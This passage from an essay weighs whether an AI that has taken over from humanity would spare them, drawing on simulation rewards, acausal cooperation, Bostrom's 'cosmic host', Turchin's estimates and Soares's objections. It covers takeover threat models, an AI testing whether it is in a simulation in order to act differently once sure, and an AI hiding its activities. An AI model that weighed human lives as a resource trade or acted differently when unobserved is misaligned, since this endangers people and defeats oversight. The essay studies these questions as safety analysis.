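A reward avoids both problems. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano suggests that humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and offer them resources if they behave kindly. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) also defends the use of simulations against Soares's objections.

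The reward has to outweigh what an AI gives up by sparing humans. Suppose the universe contains many worlds like Earth, all with equal resources. Humans build a friendly AI in 10 per cent of them and lose control to a paperclip maximizer in the other 90 per cent. Sparing humans would take a millionth of each maximizer's resources. The successful humans simulate these AIs and make real paperclips for the ones that spare their simulated humans. Sparing humans everywhere then produces more paperclips overall if the successful humans spend more than nine millionths of their resources on the reward.

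The number of simulations makes no difference if the total reward is fixed. With a thousand copies instead of one, an AI has more reason to think it is a copy, but each copy can earn only a thousandth as much. For humans, the reward would work like insurance: those who kept control of their AIs would provide the reward that protects those who lost it.

All this assumes the AI cannot tell a simulation from the real world. Soares expects it could, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation, and the AI could test for that power by trying to solve problems that require it. At first the AI might not be able to run this test, but it could keep the humans alive until it had, and then kill them.

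Soares also asks why the operators would reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. This objection is weaker if the operators are humans or their descendants, who would have an interest in how AIs treat people.

### Agents it can never meet

Some writers think an AI could have a reason to please agents that will never see what it does. Their argument relies on acausal cooperation, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting how each other reasons. In AXRP's interview with Assadi, Filan imagines two people in different galaxies, each able to do something the other would value. If each works out that the other will help only if they help too, both can benefit without exchanging a message.

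In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak calculates that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that any older one could destroy it. So it simulates the most powerful AI it can imagine, Older Brother, to negotiate its surrender in advance. Older Brother replies that it also woke up expecting to find someone stronger. Both would therefore gain from a rule that the stronger AI spares the weaker one, either by leaving it some territory or by adopting a mixture of their values.

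Older Brother then also demands that other AIs commit themselves to sparing the kind of biological creatures that built it, and threatens to destroy any AI that has not. Such creatures had to build it, so it could never have existed if an earlier AI had wiped them out. 9-tsiak agrees to spare "the planets and biological precursors of any potential superintelligences" and to hide its own activities from them.

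The bargain is not a promise to an AI's own makers. The creatures that built 9-tsiak have already produced their superintelligence, and the story does not include what happens to them. The bargain would cover humans in their position only if they might build a second superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this possibility as a reason for an AI to kill humans, because the second superintelligence could become a rival. To spare them, the AI would have to fear Older Brother more than it feared another AI from Earth.

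One reader of the story objects that an AI considering the bargain already exists, and nothing it does now can change that. It might do better to make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer any civilisation that hasn't built an AI yet. Older Brother's threat is meant to prevent this, but the reader points out that acting on the threat could be dangerous, because an AI that had conquered many civilisations might have more resources than the one trying to punish it.

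Caspar Oesterheld's version, which he calls evidential cooperation in large worlds, involves cooperation without threats. According to Filan, Oesterheld reasons that a very large universe probably contains other intelligent creatures, some of which evolved roughly as humans did and can reason about cooperation. People can therefore work out something about what these creatures are like, and should cooperate with them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains that this cooperation depends on similarity between agents and requires no negotiation. If distant agents think much as you do, your decision to help them is evidence that they will decide to help you.

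Christiano thinks this could make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation, which would probably include the survival of creatures like humans. Soares replies that the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Even if the idea is sound, the agents that think most like a superintelligence may be other superintelligences, which might not care about evolved creatures.

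*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a broader audience, the "cosmic host". This is the entity or group whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and it could include advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of simulations or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. It could influence a place it cannot reach by predicting what an AI there will do and responding in places that the host controls and the AI cares about. An AI that understood this would have a selfish reason to follow the host's norms.

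*What can we say about the cosmic host* finds five assumptions in Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilisations must be broadly rational, some must be able to coordinate, and they must have preferences about the universe at large. Others must have reason to follow some of those preferences, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability of all five holding would be about 3 per cent, still far more than one in a million.

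It is harder to say whether the host would want AIs to spare their makers. Bostrom suggests that it may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about the AI's goals. He also considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs that all have the same goal. These AIs might prefer that humans also fail at alignment, so that another AI like them comes into existence. Many of them may have killed their own makers, and would have little reason to object to a newcomer that had done the same.

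These agents would all act on a prediction of how the AI decides, not on its record, and they could make that prediction even if they never learned what happened on Earth. So an AI could not impress them by sparing humans for show. It would have to actually be disposed to spare humans, as it would to impress peers that could read its code.

### How small a chance is enough?

Turchin puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at one-half. If it is, he puts the chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour at one-tenth, and the chance that such a test is mainly about how the AI treats its makers also at one-tenth. He regards all three as minimum estimates. Multiplied together, they give a 0.5 per cent chance that the AI is in a test of this kind. If it would lose everything by failing and would use a millionth of its resources to pass, the expected benefit of sparing humans is 5,000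 times the resources used. Sparing them would still be worthwhile if the chance were a thousand times smaller.

This calculation leaves out observers that want the opposite. Assadi tells Filan that he could make up an entity with any preferences and then supposedly have to trade with it. If an AI spared humans to please one imagined observer, another might punish it for doing so.

Let *p* be the chance that an observer will reward the AI for sparing humans, *q* the chance that one will reward it for killing them, and *C* the share of its resources that sparing them takes. If either reward would be worth as much as everything the AI has, it should spare humans when

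*p* − *q* > *C*.

If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *C* is one-millionth, *q* must be below 0.4999 per cent, so friendly observers need to be only about one part in 5,000 more likely than hostile ones. But if hostile observers were slightly more likely, the AI would have a reason to kill humans even if sparing them took no resources.

A lot therefore depends on whether there is reason to think friendly observers are more likely than unfriendly ones. Filan says evolution provides one, because evolved creatures are not arbitrary inventions and he finds it hard to see why evolution would produce many that want to disrupt cooperation. Assadi answers that they might simply want something incompatible with cooperation, and that having evolved only weakly constrains what a creature wants. Filan's argument still shows that the chances of friendly and unfriendly observers needn't cancel out exactly. But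 it doesn't cover AIs that have replaced the creatures who made them, and those AIs might control much of the universe.

Turchin answers the symmetry objection differently. An AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it learns that it should have, but it can't undo killing them. This is a good reason to wait, but only while the AI expects to learn more. Bostrom notes that some selfish reasons for good behaviour depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. An AI that had explored its galaxy for a million years without finding any observers might decide it no longer had reason to wait.

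An AI might also ignore all small chances of enormous rewards, because anyone could exploit an agent that took them seriously. Turchin's message shows how easy this would be when he claims, near the end, that he can provide "infinite utility" to any AI that spends some of its resources on benevolence. He replies to the general worry about small chances by saying that the chance of being in a simulation is not small, which defends the argument about simulations better than the one about aliens.

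Sparing humans may also sometimes take more than a millionth of an AI's resources. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for an AI to kill humans after a takeover is a war with other AIs, in which getting ahead by a couple of days could win it a much larger share of all resources. During such a war, a small chance of a distant reward might not be enough reason to spare humans. Distant observers would therefore protect humans best after one AI had won, when it had no rivals left on Earth to impress.

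### Who would pay for humans?

Soares argues that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory cooperates with an agent whose behaviour depends on its own because it gets more of what it wants that way. On this view, people who sometimes assume such an AI would be generous to everyone misunderstand why it cooperates. It would exploit a rock with "cooperate" written on it, just as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. Humans who released an AI without being able to predict what it would do are in the same position as the rock.

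Soares grants that the AI would leave the rock alone if most of the wealth in the universe belonged to agents that, like GuardBot, refused to deal with anyone who exploited the rock. But he doubts that there are many such agents. To get a paperclip maximizer to spare humans, kind agents would have to use resources to make paperclips, and Soares thinks they could do more good by supporting happy lives in places where friendly AIs are already in charge.

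This argument is most convincing when the AI would have to give up a lot. Soares often has in mind a bargain for half the universe, and he thinks all the aliens who might object to a betrayal would not have that much to offer. But Christiano estimates that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans, and says that when the gain is this small, even "random decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation are quite strong".

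Soares and another commenter, who takes these trades more seriously, disagree less than they seem to. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he does not rule out a small human future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. He has not thought much about which is more likely because he is more concerned with what happens to the rest of the universe. The other commenter eventually settled on roughly a 20 per cent chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a 40 per cent chance that it would kill more than half. One reason for expecting so many deaths is that AIs might not consider such trades until it was too late.

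### What would the humans get?

A distant observer that wanted humans to survive might not care how they lived. Turchin estimates that keeping a person alive in space would take about ten tons of material, so a station for all of humanity would weigh around 100 billion tons, or about one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass. He asks an AI for one-millionth of its resources, but by his figures bare survival would take 100,000 times less. Storing information about humans would take only a few milligrams. If the AI insists on killing people, he asks it to freeze their brains or store scans of them first, so it could revive them.

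Each audience would therefore protect something different. Aliens who wanted to buy human minds might be satisfied with recordings. Older Brother wants young civilisations left untouched, which would mean no help with disease or famine. An observer that cared only whether the AI had kept its makers alive might give the AI a reason to keep people alive against their will.

Human operators of a simulation would be much better placed to ask for a good life for humans. They could insist on what Turchin calls "minimal benevolence", in which nobody dies or suffers unbearably, people are mostly free to do as they like, and the AI does not rewrite their minds against their will. He adds that most people alive today should agree that the resulting world is benevolent. The operators could check this by asking the simulated humans, though they would first have to create people whom an AI might kill.
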